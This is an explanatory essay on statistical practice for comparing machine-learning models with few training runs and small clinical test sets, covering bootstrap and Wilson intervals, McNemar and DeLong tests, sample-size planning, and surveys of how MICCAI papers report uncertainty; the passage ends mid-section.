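*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a procedure for teams that can do only a few runs. The team trains the baseline and the new version with the same seeds and takes the difference for each seed. The team may claim an improvement only if a bootstrap interval for the mean difference lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives p below 0.05.

Du tried this with three seeds on small photographs (CIFAR-10), the same photographs with unreliable training labels (CIFAR-10N) and news headlines (AG News). The small and medium changes were common training techniques that Du expected to help. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy:

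| Dataset | Change to the baseline | Mean gain [95% bootstrap interval] | Sign-flip p | Unpaired *t* test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.00 [0.00, 0.00] | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 1.82 [0.37, 2.62] | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Medium | 0.93 [0.32, 1.47] | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N | Small | 1.02 [−1.26, 2.25] | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N | Medium | 0.93 [0.35, 1.41] | 0.24 | 0.09 |
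| AG News | None | 0.00 [0.00, 0.00] | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AG News | Small | 0.64 [0.46, 0.79] | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News | Medium | 1.03 [0.76, 1.20] | 0.24 | 0.003 |

With three seeds, the sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so even a 50-point gain would miss the 0.05 threshold. The reported values of 0.24 reflect random error, because Du's program samples the sign combinations instead of listing all eight. Du presents the absence of any claimed improvement as healthy caution, but the test could not have supported such a claim. Du also expects the procedure to detect moderate gains from five runs onward, but it needs at least six, because the minimum p-value with five is 0.0625.

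The rows with no change can't check for false positives, which was their purpose, because Du trained the same program twice with the same settings and seeds and so compared identical accuracies. A useful control would repeatedly train one method with two different sets of seeds and count how often the procedure finds a difference between them. Without such a control, the table also can't show that the unpaired *t* test is too lenient. The test's two significant results are for changes that Du chose because they should help, so those results may be correct.

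The bootstrap half of the rule would be too lenient on its own. When all three differences are positive, every resampled average is positive too, so the interval lies above zero. If two methods are equally good, this happens by chance one time in eight, so the bootstrap alone would falsely report an improvement at least 12.5% of the time. Knopov and Shvai also found that bootstrap intervals can be too narrow with very few runs. In one set of simulations with two runs per method, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only 84% of the time.

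### When a shared seed pairs two runs

Du recommends training both methods with the same seeds because their scores should then rise and fall together. If the correlation between same-seed scores is ρ and both methods have the same run SD, the variance of the mean difference over *n* pairs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean difference}) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{SD}^2\,(1-\rho)}{n}$$

A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to a tenth. A correlation of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative one increases it.

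Results from runs that share a seed can be highly correlated. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy, using 22 seeds. The seed controlled the simulation's starting conditions and random events, so both policies were tested in much the same economy. The same-seed correlations were between 0.68 and 0.99. For one measure of wealth inequality, the paired interval for the effect was −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018.

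A seed has much less influence when it only sets the starting weights of a neural network and the order of the cases. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a network twice with identical seeds but changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the training data, the accuracies differed by 10 points. They ended up close together again, but over many repetitions this change produced nearly as much variation between runs as all the other sources of randomness combined. Jordan likewise found that, after long training, networks that shared a seed except for a 0.1% change to one weight disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. After short training, the shared seed still reduced disagreement somewhat, from about 8.5% to 7.0–7.5%.

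Two competing methods differ by far more than one weight. If their networks have different shapes, the same seed doesn't give them the same starting weights. Knopov and Shvai made two comparisons with ten shared seeds each, and the correlations between the paired results were −0.23 and −0.44, neither distinguishable from zero. In a third comparison, with 25 pairs, the two models in each pair started from the same pretrained network, and the correlation was 0.48.

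Pairing two runs by seed number is therefore useful only if the seed fixes something that affects both scores in the same direction, such as a pretrained network or the choice of training and test patients. Du argues for pairing because both models do better on easy data splits, but used the same split for every run.

Pairing can also widen the interval when runs are few. In the invented example, the differences are 2, 3 and 1 points, and the same-seed correlation is 0.5, though three pairs are far too few to estimate it reliably. Pairing reduces the standard error from 0.82 to 0.58, but three differences leave only two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30 and the interval becomes slightly wider, from −0.5 to 4.5 points. With three pairs, the correlation has to exceed about 0.58 before pairing narrows the interval.

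### How many runs a team needs

A team can work out the number of runs in advance from the run SD and the smallest relevant difference, Δ. For p below 0.05, the observed difference must exceed about 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. With *n* runs per method, the standard error is SD × √(2/*n*), so

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mathrm{SD}^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\mathrm{SD}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

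The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers, because it treats the SD as known:

| True difference | Runs per method, formula | Runs per method, *t* test | Chance of p < 0.05 with three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SDs | 4 | 6 | 46% |
| 1.5 SDs | 8 | 9 | 29% |
| 1 SD | 16 | 17 | 16% |
| 0.5 SD | 64 | 64 | 8% |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which does this calculation for AI agents, found a median SD between runs of 1.5 points. With that SD, the formula gives 9 runs per agent to detect an improvement of 2 points and 36 to detect an improvement of 1 point.

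The SD is hard to know in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of perhaps ten seeds. If the invented team uses its existing runs as the pilot and cares about a gain of 2 points, it needs six runs per method with an SD of 1.0. But Jordan's formula, applied to the 13% error rate on 100 patients, predicted a run SD of 2.5, which would require 26 runs per method.

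Planning with the pilot's unadjusted SD tends to produce experiments that are too small, because a small sample underestimates the SD more often than it overestimates it. Knopov and Shvai tested this on their 1,000 trainings by planning equivalence tests from pilots of five runs per method. The target success rate was 80%, but the experiments succeeded only 60–66% of the time. Using the upper 80% confidence limit for the variance raised the success rate to 78–80% but required about one and a half times as many runs. For the invented team, that limit gives an SD of about 1.56 and 11 runs per method.

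Without such planning, *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) first compared a new method with its baselines using five seeds, and a rank test found no significant difference in one noisy setting. The authors then estimated that, if the baselines' worst results were 1.5 times as bad as the new method's, the test had only a 33% chance of detecting the difference, against 69% with ten seeds and 84% with fifteen. With fifteen seeds, every comparison gave p below 0.002. Results that strong remain convincing even though the authors added seeds after the first test, but a team that keeps adding runs until p drops below 0.05 will have a false positive rate above 5%.

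The obvious objection to more runs is the computing time. Summers and Dinneen call repeated training "extremely wasteful", and for large models it can be impractical. A *Nanopath* run takes about an hour of training and up to 25 minutes of evaluation on one graphics processor. Comparing eight methods would take about eight days with 17 runs each, and about a month with 64 runs each. Bosma and colleagues needed 180 hours for one ensemble. At that rate, 17 runs of a single method would take more than four months.

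Many models for small clinical datasets train in minutes, and teams that stop at three runs of these do so more from habit than necessity. A team that can't do more can publish all three scores with the interval for the difference between methods, and say the ranking is undecided if that interval includes zero. Extra runs would not reduce the uncertainty from having only 100 test patients.

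## How many test patients a score needs

Suppose the invented team runs the new method thirty times, and the scores again average 87.0 with an SD of 1.0. The 95% confidence interval for the mean over seeds narrows from ±2.5 points to ±0.4. But all thirty models classified the same 100 patients. With 100 other patients, all thirty scores might have been four points lower, and retraining the model and testing it on the same patients could not reveal this.

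A model's score can vary considerably depending on which patients happen to be in the test set. A single trained model that correctly classifies exactly 87% of all such patients would get between 80 and 93 right in about 96% of random samples of 100. The run SD does not measure this variation.

### An interval for accuracy

The simplest interval for an accuracy is the Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share of correct predictions, $\hat p$. The standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test patients. For 87 correct out of 100, the interval runs from 80.4% to 93.6%. The method fails when the observed accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 of 20 patients right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake.

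The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true accuracy *p* that is compatible with the observed share, using the standard error that *p* itself would produce:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If the model gets *x* of the *n* patients right, solving this for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{x + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{x(n-x)/n + z^2/4}}{n+z^2}$$

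Run 3 of the new method got 87 of 100 right, and *z*² is 3.84:

1. The centre is (87 + 1.92) / 103.84 = 0.856.
2. The half-width is 1.96 × √(87 × 13/100 + 0.96) / 103.84 = 0.066.
3. The interval runs from 79.0% to 92.2%.

The interval extends 8 points below the observed 87% and 5 above, because scores vary more from sample to sample when a model's true accuracy is lower. For 20 correct out of 20, the Wilson interval is 83.9% to 100%.

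With the same accuracy and more patients, the interval narrows slowly:

| Correct / test patients | 95% Wilson interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 23 | 67.9% to 95.5% | 27.6 |
| 87 / 100 | 79.0% to 92.2% | 13.2 |
| 174 / 200 | 81.6% to 91.0% | 9.3 |
| 435 / 500 | 83.8% to 89.7% | 5.9 |
| 870 / 1,000 | 84.8% to 88.9% | 4.2 |
| 4,350 / 5,000 | 86.0% to 87.9% | 1.9 |

Halving the width takes about four times as many patients.

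### The bootstrap for AUROC and Dice

AUROC and the Dice score are not shares of correct answers, so the Wilson formula does not apply to them. A bootstrap over patients works for both. For AUROC and 100 test patients, the steps are:

1. List each patient's true diagnosis and the score that the trained model gave.
2. Draw 100 patients at random from this list, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients will appear several times, and about 37 will not appear at all.
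3. Calculate the AUROC of the drawn patients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

This version is called the percentile bootstrap. For a mean Dice score, step 1 is to list each patient's Dice score and step 3 is to take the average. The method requires no retraining, and the calculation usually takes seconds.

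If the table reports a mean over several runs, the team can keep each patient's results from all runs together and average over the runs in step 3. The interval then describes how those particular trained models perform on new patients, and doesn't include variation from training with different random seeds.

The *t* formula for a confidence interval also works for a mean Dice score, with the SD across patients in place of the run SD. With an SD of 0.22 and 100 patients, the interval extends 0.044 either side of the mean. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) concludes that such simple formulas are a reasonable guide for planning the size of a test set.

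### How many patients are enough

André and colleagues tested how these intervals behave on medical images. They used results from 19 trained models for each of 12 segmentation tasks (outlining a structure) and 12 classification tasks, giving 456 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they smoothed the recorded results into an artificial population with a known true score. They then drew up to 10,000 samples of a given size, calculated an interval from each, and measured the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true score. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

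To get an interval 0.1 wide (10 percentage points), a study typically needs about 50 patients for segmentation and about 250 for classification. André and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information each patient provides. A classification is either right or wrong, while a Dice score for segmentation summarises thousands of pixels.

Both figures are rough guides. By the Wilson formula, about 250 patients are needed for an accuracy of 80%, and about 175 for 87%. For the Dice score, the median SD across patients was 0.22. With that SD, 50 cases give a confidence interval about 0.125 wide, and about 75 are needed to narrow it to 0.1.

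A confidence interval 0.05 wide is still large compared with a claimed gain of two points. Reaching that width typically took about 250 test cases for mean Dice and 1,000 for balanced accuracy, while 1,000 were not enough for AUROC. The number needed also varied by task, and a quarter of the segmentation combinations needed fewer than 50 cases.

In very small samples, the choice of method matters too. With ten test cases, the typical coverage was:

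| Score | Method | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice | *t* formula | 92.5% |
| Mean Dice | Bootstrap (three versions) | 88–89% |
| Accuracy | Wilson | close to 95% |
| Accuracy | Percentile bootstrap | 91% |
| Accuracy | BCa bootstrap | 88% |

The Wilson interval's advantage mostly disappears above 25 cases, and the *t* formula's by about 50. With ten cases, even intervals with good coverage were about 0.5 wide for classification and 0.2 for segmentation, which is too wide to be useful.

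BCa, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated", refines the percentile bootstrap by shifting its two cut-off points to allow for bias and a lopsided distribution. It works well for a mean, often better than the percentile version in small samples, but it fails badly for a median, and its coverage gets worse as patients are added. The correction depends on how the score changes when each patient is left out in turn. The mean changes by a slightly different amount for each patient, but the median can take at most three values, however many patients there are. These are too few to estimate the correction, and if they are all the same, the formula divides zero by zero.

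This mistake is easy to make because BCa is the default in SciPy, a software library many researchers use. The percentile version had adequate coverage, so it is the better choice for a team that reports a median Dice score. *Some Hidden Traps of Confidence Intervals in Medical Image Segmentation*, an earlier paper from the same group, found that two common bootstrap methods fail for medians.

These coverage figures come from smoothed copies of real test sets, some of them small. A rare kind of failure absent from the original test set is also absent from the copy. André and colleagues found that most of the worst segmentation intervals involved a few patients with extreme scores. If a program fails completely on 2% of patients, a test set of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. The interval will then be too narrow and too optimistic.

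### Rare conditions

Suppose only ten of the invented team's 100 patients have the disease. A program that calls everybody healthy would get 90 right, three more than the new method. Accuracy is then a poor measure, and the team should report sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the program detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears). If the new method detects 9 of the 10 and clears 78 of the 90, the results are:

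| Measure | Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 9 / 10 = 90% | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| Specificity | 78 / 90 = 87% | 78.1% to 92.2% |

One more missed patient would lower the sensitivity by ten points. To get an interval 10 points wide around a sensitivity of 90%, the team needs about 140 patients with the disease. If it recruits patients as they come and one in ten is sick, it needs to test about 1,400 people.

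AUROC has the same weakness, even though it uses all 100 patients. It compares every sick patient with every healthy one, which makes 900 pairs here, but every pair includes one of the same ten sick patients. For an AUROC of 0.90, a standard approximation gives a standard error of 0.066 with 10 sick and 90 healthy patients, and 0.032 with 50 of each.

Scores that weight all classes equally can depend on even fewer cases. One classification test set André and colleagues used has 823 images in six classes, with only two images in the rarest class. Misclassifying one of those two lowers the balanced accuracy by 8.3 points, compared with less than 0.1 for an image from the largest class.

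The bootstrap cannot fix this, because it only resamples the cases it has. In a collection of skin images, 98% belonged to one class. Seven of the models had a true accuracy of 98%, which a program could match by putting every image in that class. With 50 test images, the percentile bootstrap interval contained the true accuracy only 57–69% of the time, depending on the model. A model with 98% accuracy makes no mistakes in 36% of such samples. Every resample is then perfect too, so the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. The Wilson interval for 50 correct out of 50 would be 92.9% to 100%, which includes the true accuracy. For balanced accuracy on the same collection, the bootstrap's coverage fell as low as 8% for one model.

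### Several images from one patient

All of these methods treat the test cases as independent. Medical datasets often contain several scans, slices or video frames from each patient, and a program that misreads one of them will probably misread others from the same person. As with correlated runs, this makes the average less certain. With *m* images per patient and a correlation of ρ between two images of the same patient, the variance is larger than for independent images by a factor of

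$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose the invented team had ten images from each of its 100 patients and classified 870 of the 1,000 correctly. Treating the images as independent gives an interval from 84.8% to 88.9%. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 images give about as much information as 182 independent ones. The interval then widens to roughly 81% to 91%. With a correlation of 1, they would give only as much information as 100 independent images.

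The remedy is to resample patients instead of images. In step 2 of the bootstrap, the team draws a patient and takes all of that patient's images. It should also decide beforehand whether to average the score over images or patients, since averaging over images gives more weight to patients with more images.

Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, compared two bootstraps on videos of operations. One drew single frames, and the other drew whole videos and then frames within them. For outlining surgical instruments in 2,231 frames from only ten videos, the second bootstrap gave intervals for the Dice score that were typically 2.3 times as wide. For recognising what the surgeon was doing in another dataset, with 3,946 frames from 45 videos, the intervals were 7.2 times as wide for one version of accuracy and 13.3 times as wide for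 another common score. A factor of 7.2 means that the 3,946 frames gave about as much information as 76 independent ones.

Even the wider intervals for the instrument task may be too narrow, because they depend on ten videos, and bootstrap intervals from ten cases tend to miss the true value too often. Reinke and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty only at the level where cases are independent, usually the patient or the operation. Tests of language models have a similar problem when questions share a text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for such groups can more than triple standard errors.

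### What published papers report

Few papers give any of these intervals. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. Of these papers, 83% claimed to outperform the state of the art, but 54.8% gave no measure of variability and only one gave confidence intervals. About a fifth gave an SD, most without explaining how they had calculated it.

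The researchers then estimated the missing intervals. In data from an earlier competition, the SD of the Dice score across patients was quite closely related to the mean, and was smaller when the mean was high. They fitted a curve to this relationship and checked it against 56 other competitions, where the predicted interval widths were usually close to the real ones. They could then use the curve to calculate an interval from only the mean Dice score and the number of test cases, which 77 of the papers reported in a usable form.

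The winning method's interval had a median width of 0.03, or 0.015 on either side of its score. Its median lead over the runner-up was 0.01, so the typical lead was smaller than the uncertainty in the winner's own score. In 65% of the papers, the runner-up's mean lay inside the winner's interval.

That doesn't make 65% of the claims false, because when two methods are tested on the same patients, the difference between their scores can be more certain than either score. Christodoulou and colleagues say they were asking whether readers can trust the reported means, which is a different question from whether one method beats another. They are still right that, to be consistent, authors who think a difference of 0.01 is worth publishing should also care that the true score could be 0.015 lower than the one they report.

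Journals were not clearly better. *How precise are performance estimates for typical medical image segmentation tasks?* (2022) surveyed 51 papers on 3D segmentation in a leading imaging journal, and only three gave confidence intervals or standard errors. Among the papers with an independent test set, the median test set size was 21 cases. According to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), among MICCAI 2023 papers that reported any uncertainty, 12% of classification papers used confidence intervals, compared with 1% of segmentation papers.

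The little evidence on change since then is not encouraging. Reinke and colleagues examined 46 papers on surgical AI from MICCAI 2023, one of which gave confidence intervals, and then 89 from MICCAI 2025. They found no systematic improvement in how the papers tested their methods. The share of papers that left it unclear whether the test set had been used during development rose from 37% to 74%. Only one person did the second screening, using a simpler protocol. Surgery is also a small part of medical imaging, so other areas may have changed more.

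### When the test set is fixed

Researchers who work with public benchmarks sometimes object that sampling error is irrelevant to them because everybody uses the same test patients and nobody will ever draw new ones. They see the benchmark score as simply a fact.

This is right for some purposes. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, argues that the fixed set is the proper target when researchers are interested in the benchmark itself, as when they compare two language models on the same published problems. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences between the problems are not noise. If the problems represent a larger population of tasks, the uncertainty has to include the choice of problems.

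The two targets can need very different intervals. Ye gives an extreme case in which a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its score on the benchmark is exactly 50% every time, but its score on a new set of problems would vary. Ye also cites a study of code-writing models in which the usual interval, computed by pooling all repeated answers, was about twice as wide as needed for the fixed problems and about half as wide as needed for new ones.

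If the goal is to estimate performance on new cases, repeated runs are again a poor substitute for more cases. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways of allocating a limited number of model calls on a multiple-choice exam. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that put new questions first. A clinical team can't add patients as easily as exam questions, which is one reason adding seeds instead is tempting.

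Claims in clinical papers are almost always about the larger population of patients. A sentence such as "our method detects the disease more accurately" is about the people a hospital will use the program on, who are not in the benchmark.

A better objection is that benchmark patients are rarely a random sample of any patient population. They may all come from one specialist clinic, or include only patients whose scans were good enough. The interval assumes random sampling, so it leaves out any error from this selection. The real uncertainty about future patients is usually larger, which is a reason to treat 79.0% to 92.2% as the minimum range. Authors who leave out the interval because the test set is fixed can only make claims about that test set. In the invented example, they could say that the new method classified, on average, two more of these 100 people correctly.

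## Comparing two methods on the same patients

Comparing two methods requires a confidence interval for the difference in their accuracy. Suppose one trained model gets 87 of 100 patients right and another gets 85. Their 95% Wilson intervals are 79.0% to 92.2% and 76.7% to 90.7%. The large overlap doesn't show that the methods are tied, because each interval describes only one model's accuracy.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the comparison

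Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test for a difference, even between unrelated groups. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, gives the example of two 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, that overlap even though a test of the difference gives p = 0.03. The standard errors are 1 and 4, so the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1. Judging by overlap is too strict because it in effect adds the two standard errors, which gives 5.

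According to the same guide, if one interval contains the other group's estimate, the difference will not be significant. That holds for separate groups but can fail when both models classify the same patients. Suppose two models get 870 and 850 of the same 1,000 patients right. Their intervals are 84.8% to 88.9% and 82.7% to 87.1%, so each contains the other's estimate. The p-value still depends on how often the models disagree:

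| Only the new model right | Only the baseline right | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 70 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 120 | 100 | 0.18 |

All three rows have the same two accuracies and the same two intervals. A patient whom both models get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the gap between their accuracies. The fewer patients the models disagree about, the less that gap can vary by chance. A results table with only two accuracies and two intervals doesn't show how many patients the models disagree about, so readers cannot reconstruct the comparison from it.

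### One run of each method

Suppose the invented team takes one run of the new method, with 87 patients right, and one run of the best baseline, with 85 right. Patient by patient, the results are:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New method right** | 80 | 7 |
| **New method wrong** | 5 | 8 |

Only the 12 discordant patients, whom one model gets right and the other does not, can favour either model. If the two models are equally accurate, each of these patients is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how often 12 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 5:

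$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{12}{k}\frac{1}{2^{12}} = 2 \times \frac{1586}{4096} = 0.77$$

So the two-patient lead does not show that the new model is better. With 12 discordant patients, p falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 10 to 2.

This exact version of the test is too cautious. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated its false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The rate averaged 2.0%, although the test allows 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios, and it detects more real differences than the exact version. A study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant had 7 discordant pairs one way and 1 the other, which gives an exact p-value of 0.070 and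 a mid-p value of 0.039. For the invented team, the mid-p value is 0.58, which doesn't change the conclusion.

The team should also report the size of the difference with an interval. If *b* and *c* are the two discordant counts and *n* the number of patients, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{12-0.04}}{100} = 0.0346$$

or 3.46 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.8 to 8.8 points. If the team had tested the two models on separate groups of 100 patients, the standard error would have been 4.9 points. Pairing halves the variance here, which is worth as much as doubling the number of patients, and it costs nothing except keeping the individual predictions.

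How many patients would be enough? To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two trained models that disagree on a share *D* of patients, a team needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,D}{\Delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.12}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}350$$

If the models disagreed on only 4% of patients, about 780 patients would be enough. The team can't be sure of the true share, because its estimate of 12% is based on only 12 patients on whom the models disagreed. The 95% interval for that share runs from 7% to 20%, so the required number could be between about 1,400 and 3,900.

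### Dice scores and AUROC

For Dice scores, the team subtracts one model's score from the other's for each patient and applies the *t* formula to the differences. AUROC is harder, because a single patient has no AUROC. The usual choice is DeLong's test, which works as follows:

1. For each sick patient, find the share of healthy patients to whom the model gave a lower score. For each healthy patient, find the share of sick patients to whom it gave a higher score. The average over either group is the AUROC.
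2. Do the same for the other model, and subtract the two shares for each patient.
3. Calculate the variance of these differences among the sick patients and divide it by their number. Do the same for the healthy patients. The sum of the two results is the squared standard error of the difference in AUROC.
4. Divide the difference in AUROC by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution.

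The test applies only to tasks with two classes. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that the test relies on a normal approximation for large samples. That approximation is doubtful with ten sick patients.

The test also assumes that both models are already trained and that the test patients weren't used to train them. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, defend the test against earlier papers that had found it far too conservative when models were tested on the same patients used to train them. In simulations with two fixed models and new patients, Chen and colleagues got a false positive rate close to the intended 5%. They stress that the standard error doesn't account for changes to the model, so the test doesn't cover what would happen after retraining.

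*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a benchmark on pneumonia in children, reports both separate intervals and DeLong tests on the same roughly 620 test images. Even with pairing, most differences among the pretrained networks were not statistically significant. The tests used one seed, so they compare only those particular trained models. McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap have the same restriction. When Bosma and colleagues applied the paired bootstrap to retrained copies of the same program, it too often identified one copy as better.

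### Putting patients and runs together

A claim about the training methods has to allow for both sources of luck. The invented team has a patient standard error of 3.46 points from one run of each method, and a run SD of 1.0 for each method over three runs. The variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{3.46^2 + \frac{2 \times 1.0^2}{3}} = 3.55$$

The 95% interval for the difference is now −5.0 to 9.0 points, about three times as wide as the interval of −0.3 to 4.3 from the six run scores alone. Nearly all of the width comes from variation among the patients.

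This calculation is approximate. Some of the disagreement between two single runs is luck in training, which averaging three runs would reduce, so the sum includes part of that luck twice and overstates the uncertainty. Treating the run SDs as known has the opposite effect, because three runs estimate them poorly. Neither error matters much while the patient term is so large.

The run term does matter for planning. If the run SD stayed at 1.0, three runs per method would contribute a standard error of 0.82 points, however many patients the team tested. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, the team needs a total standard error of at most 0.71. Three runs per method would therefore be too few to compare the training methods, even though the 2,350 patients would be enough to compare two trained models. With ten runs per method, the team would need about 3,900 patients.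 It may need fewer, because Jordan's work suggests that the run SD tends to shrink on larger test sets.

With the individual predictions, a team can replace the rough sum with a bootstrap over patients and runs:

1. Store every prediction in its own row, with the patient, the run, the method and the correct diagnosis. The invented team would have 100 × 3 × 2 = 600 rows.
2. For each patient, subtract the share of the baseline's runs that were right from the share of the new method's runs that were right. If the new method got a patient right in all three runs and the baseline in one, the difference is 2/3. The average over the 100 patients is the observed gap, 2.0 points.
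3. Draw 100 patients at random with replacement, and use the same patients for both methods.
4. Draw three of the new method's runs with replacement, and separately three of the baseline's. If runs come in real pairs, for example because each pair shares a pretrained network, draw whole pairs.
5. Recalculate the average difference for the drawn patients and runs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

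For AUROC, the team calculates the score of each drawn run on the drawn patients, averages the scores over runs, and then subtracts one method's average from the other's. The figure of 10,000 resamples comes from *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), which argues that two people analysing the same data should not reach different answers because of random resampling.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced this procedure under the name Multi-Bootstrap, along with 25 copies of the language model BERT that differ only in their seed. One experiment compared two ways of weakening gender stereotypes in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The test covered 60 occupations, with 25 seeds for each method. The one-sided p-value depended on what the researchers resampled:

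| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Analyzing the seeds alone would have made one method look clearly better. In clinical work, the more common shortcut is to resample only the test cases, often after averaging each patient's results over the runs. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of long-term recordings from individuals and households, warns that averaging first treats the choice of seeds as if it added no uncertainty.

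Knopov and Shvai simulated comparisons with 4,000 test images and a standard deviation of 0.01 in AUROC between runs. When they resampled only the images, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because the intervals narrowed as the estimate improved. Resampling both images and runs produced intervals that contained the true difference 94–95% of the time with five to eight runs.

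Bootstrapping over *k* runs multiplies the estimated variance of their mean by (*k* − 1)/*k*, so with three runs the estimate is a third too small. For the invented team, this lowers the total standard error only from 3.55 to 3.52. With 10,000 patients and the same run SD, the standard error would be 15% too small. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* advises that it may be better not to bootstrap the very smallest samples.

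The procedure can also produce intervals that are too wide. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, when the run SD was only 0.002, the intervals contained the true difference 98–100% of the time. Most of the random variation then came from how a particular run handled a particular image, and resampling both images and runs counts that variation more than once.

For three runs or fewer, Knopov and Shvai recommend an interval based on the *t* distribution and the run scores, but it describes only the existing test patients. A team with three runs that wants to generalise to new patients can add the variances by hand, using the stored predictions:

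$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{s_d^2}{n} + \frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{k}$$

Here *s<sub>d</sub>* is the SD across patients of the differences from step 2, and *s<sub>A</sub>* and *s<sub>B</sub>* are the two run SDs. This keeps the full run variance.

### Mixed-effects models

A regression can also test for a difference between two methods, as the bootstrap does. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, recommend linear mixed-effects models, which split the variation in scores into parts. Their basic model treats each score as the sum of the method's average, a term for how easy the test case is, and a remainder. They fit it twice, once with a common average for both methods and once with separate averages, and use a likelihood ratio test to check whether separate averages fit significantly better.

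To compare training methods over several runs, the model needs two further terms:

$$y_{imr} = \mu_m + p_i + q_{im} + t_{mr} + \varepsilon_{imr}$$

The score of patient *i* under method *m* in run *r* depends on the method's average (μ), how difficult the patient is in general (*p*), how difficult the patient is for that method in particular (*q*), a chance effect shared by all patients in that run (*t*), and a remainder (ε). If the analysis leaves out *q*, three runs on one patient count almost like three different patients. A method can also look better because one of its runs happened to do well on the whole test set, if the analysis leaves out *t*.

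These models can handle unequal numbers of runs. They can also test whether an advantage depends on the case, as Hagmann and colleagues did with the readability of texts, and a clinical team could do the same with age or scan quality. But they require more assumptions. If each result is either right or wrong, the model should be logistic, which expresses the advantage in odds instead of percentage points. The model also has to estimate the variance of *t* from the same three runs per method, so it provides no more information than the bootstrap about chance variation in training. For a simple comparison of two methods, the bootstrap is easier to explain and check.

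### How many published leads could be luck

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou and colleagues applied a paired calculation to published results. They added 126 classification papers to the 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, for a total of 347. More than 80% of the classification papers also claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of them, and 10% of the segmentation papers, included a significance test.

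For each paper with enough information, the researchers estimated the probability that the runner-up was in truth at least as good as the winner. They call this the probability of a false claim. For classification, let *x*₁ be the number of test cases that only the winner gets right and *x*₂ the number that only the runner-up gets right, with true shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in the wider population. The calculation starts by treating all possible shares as equally plausible and then updates them with the results:

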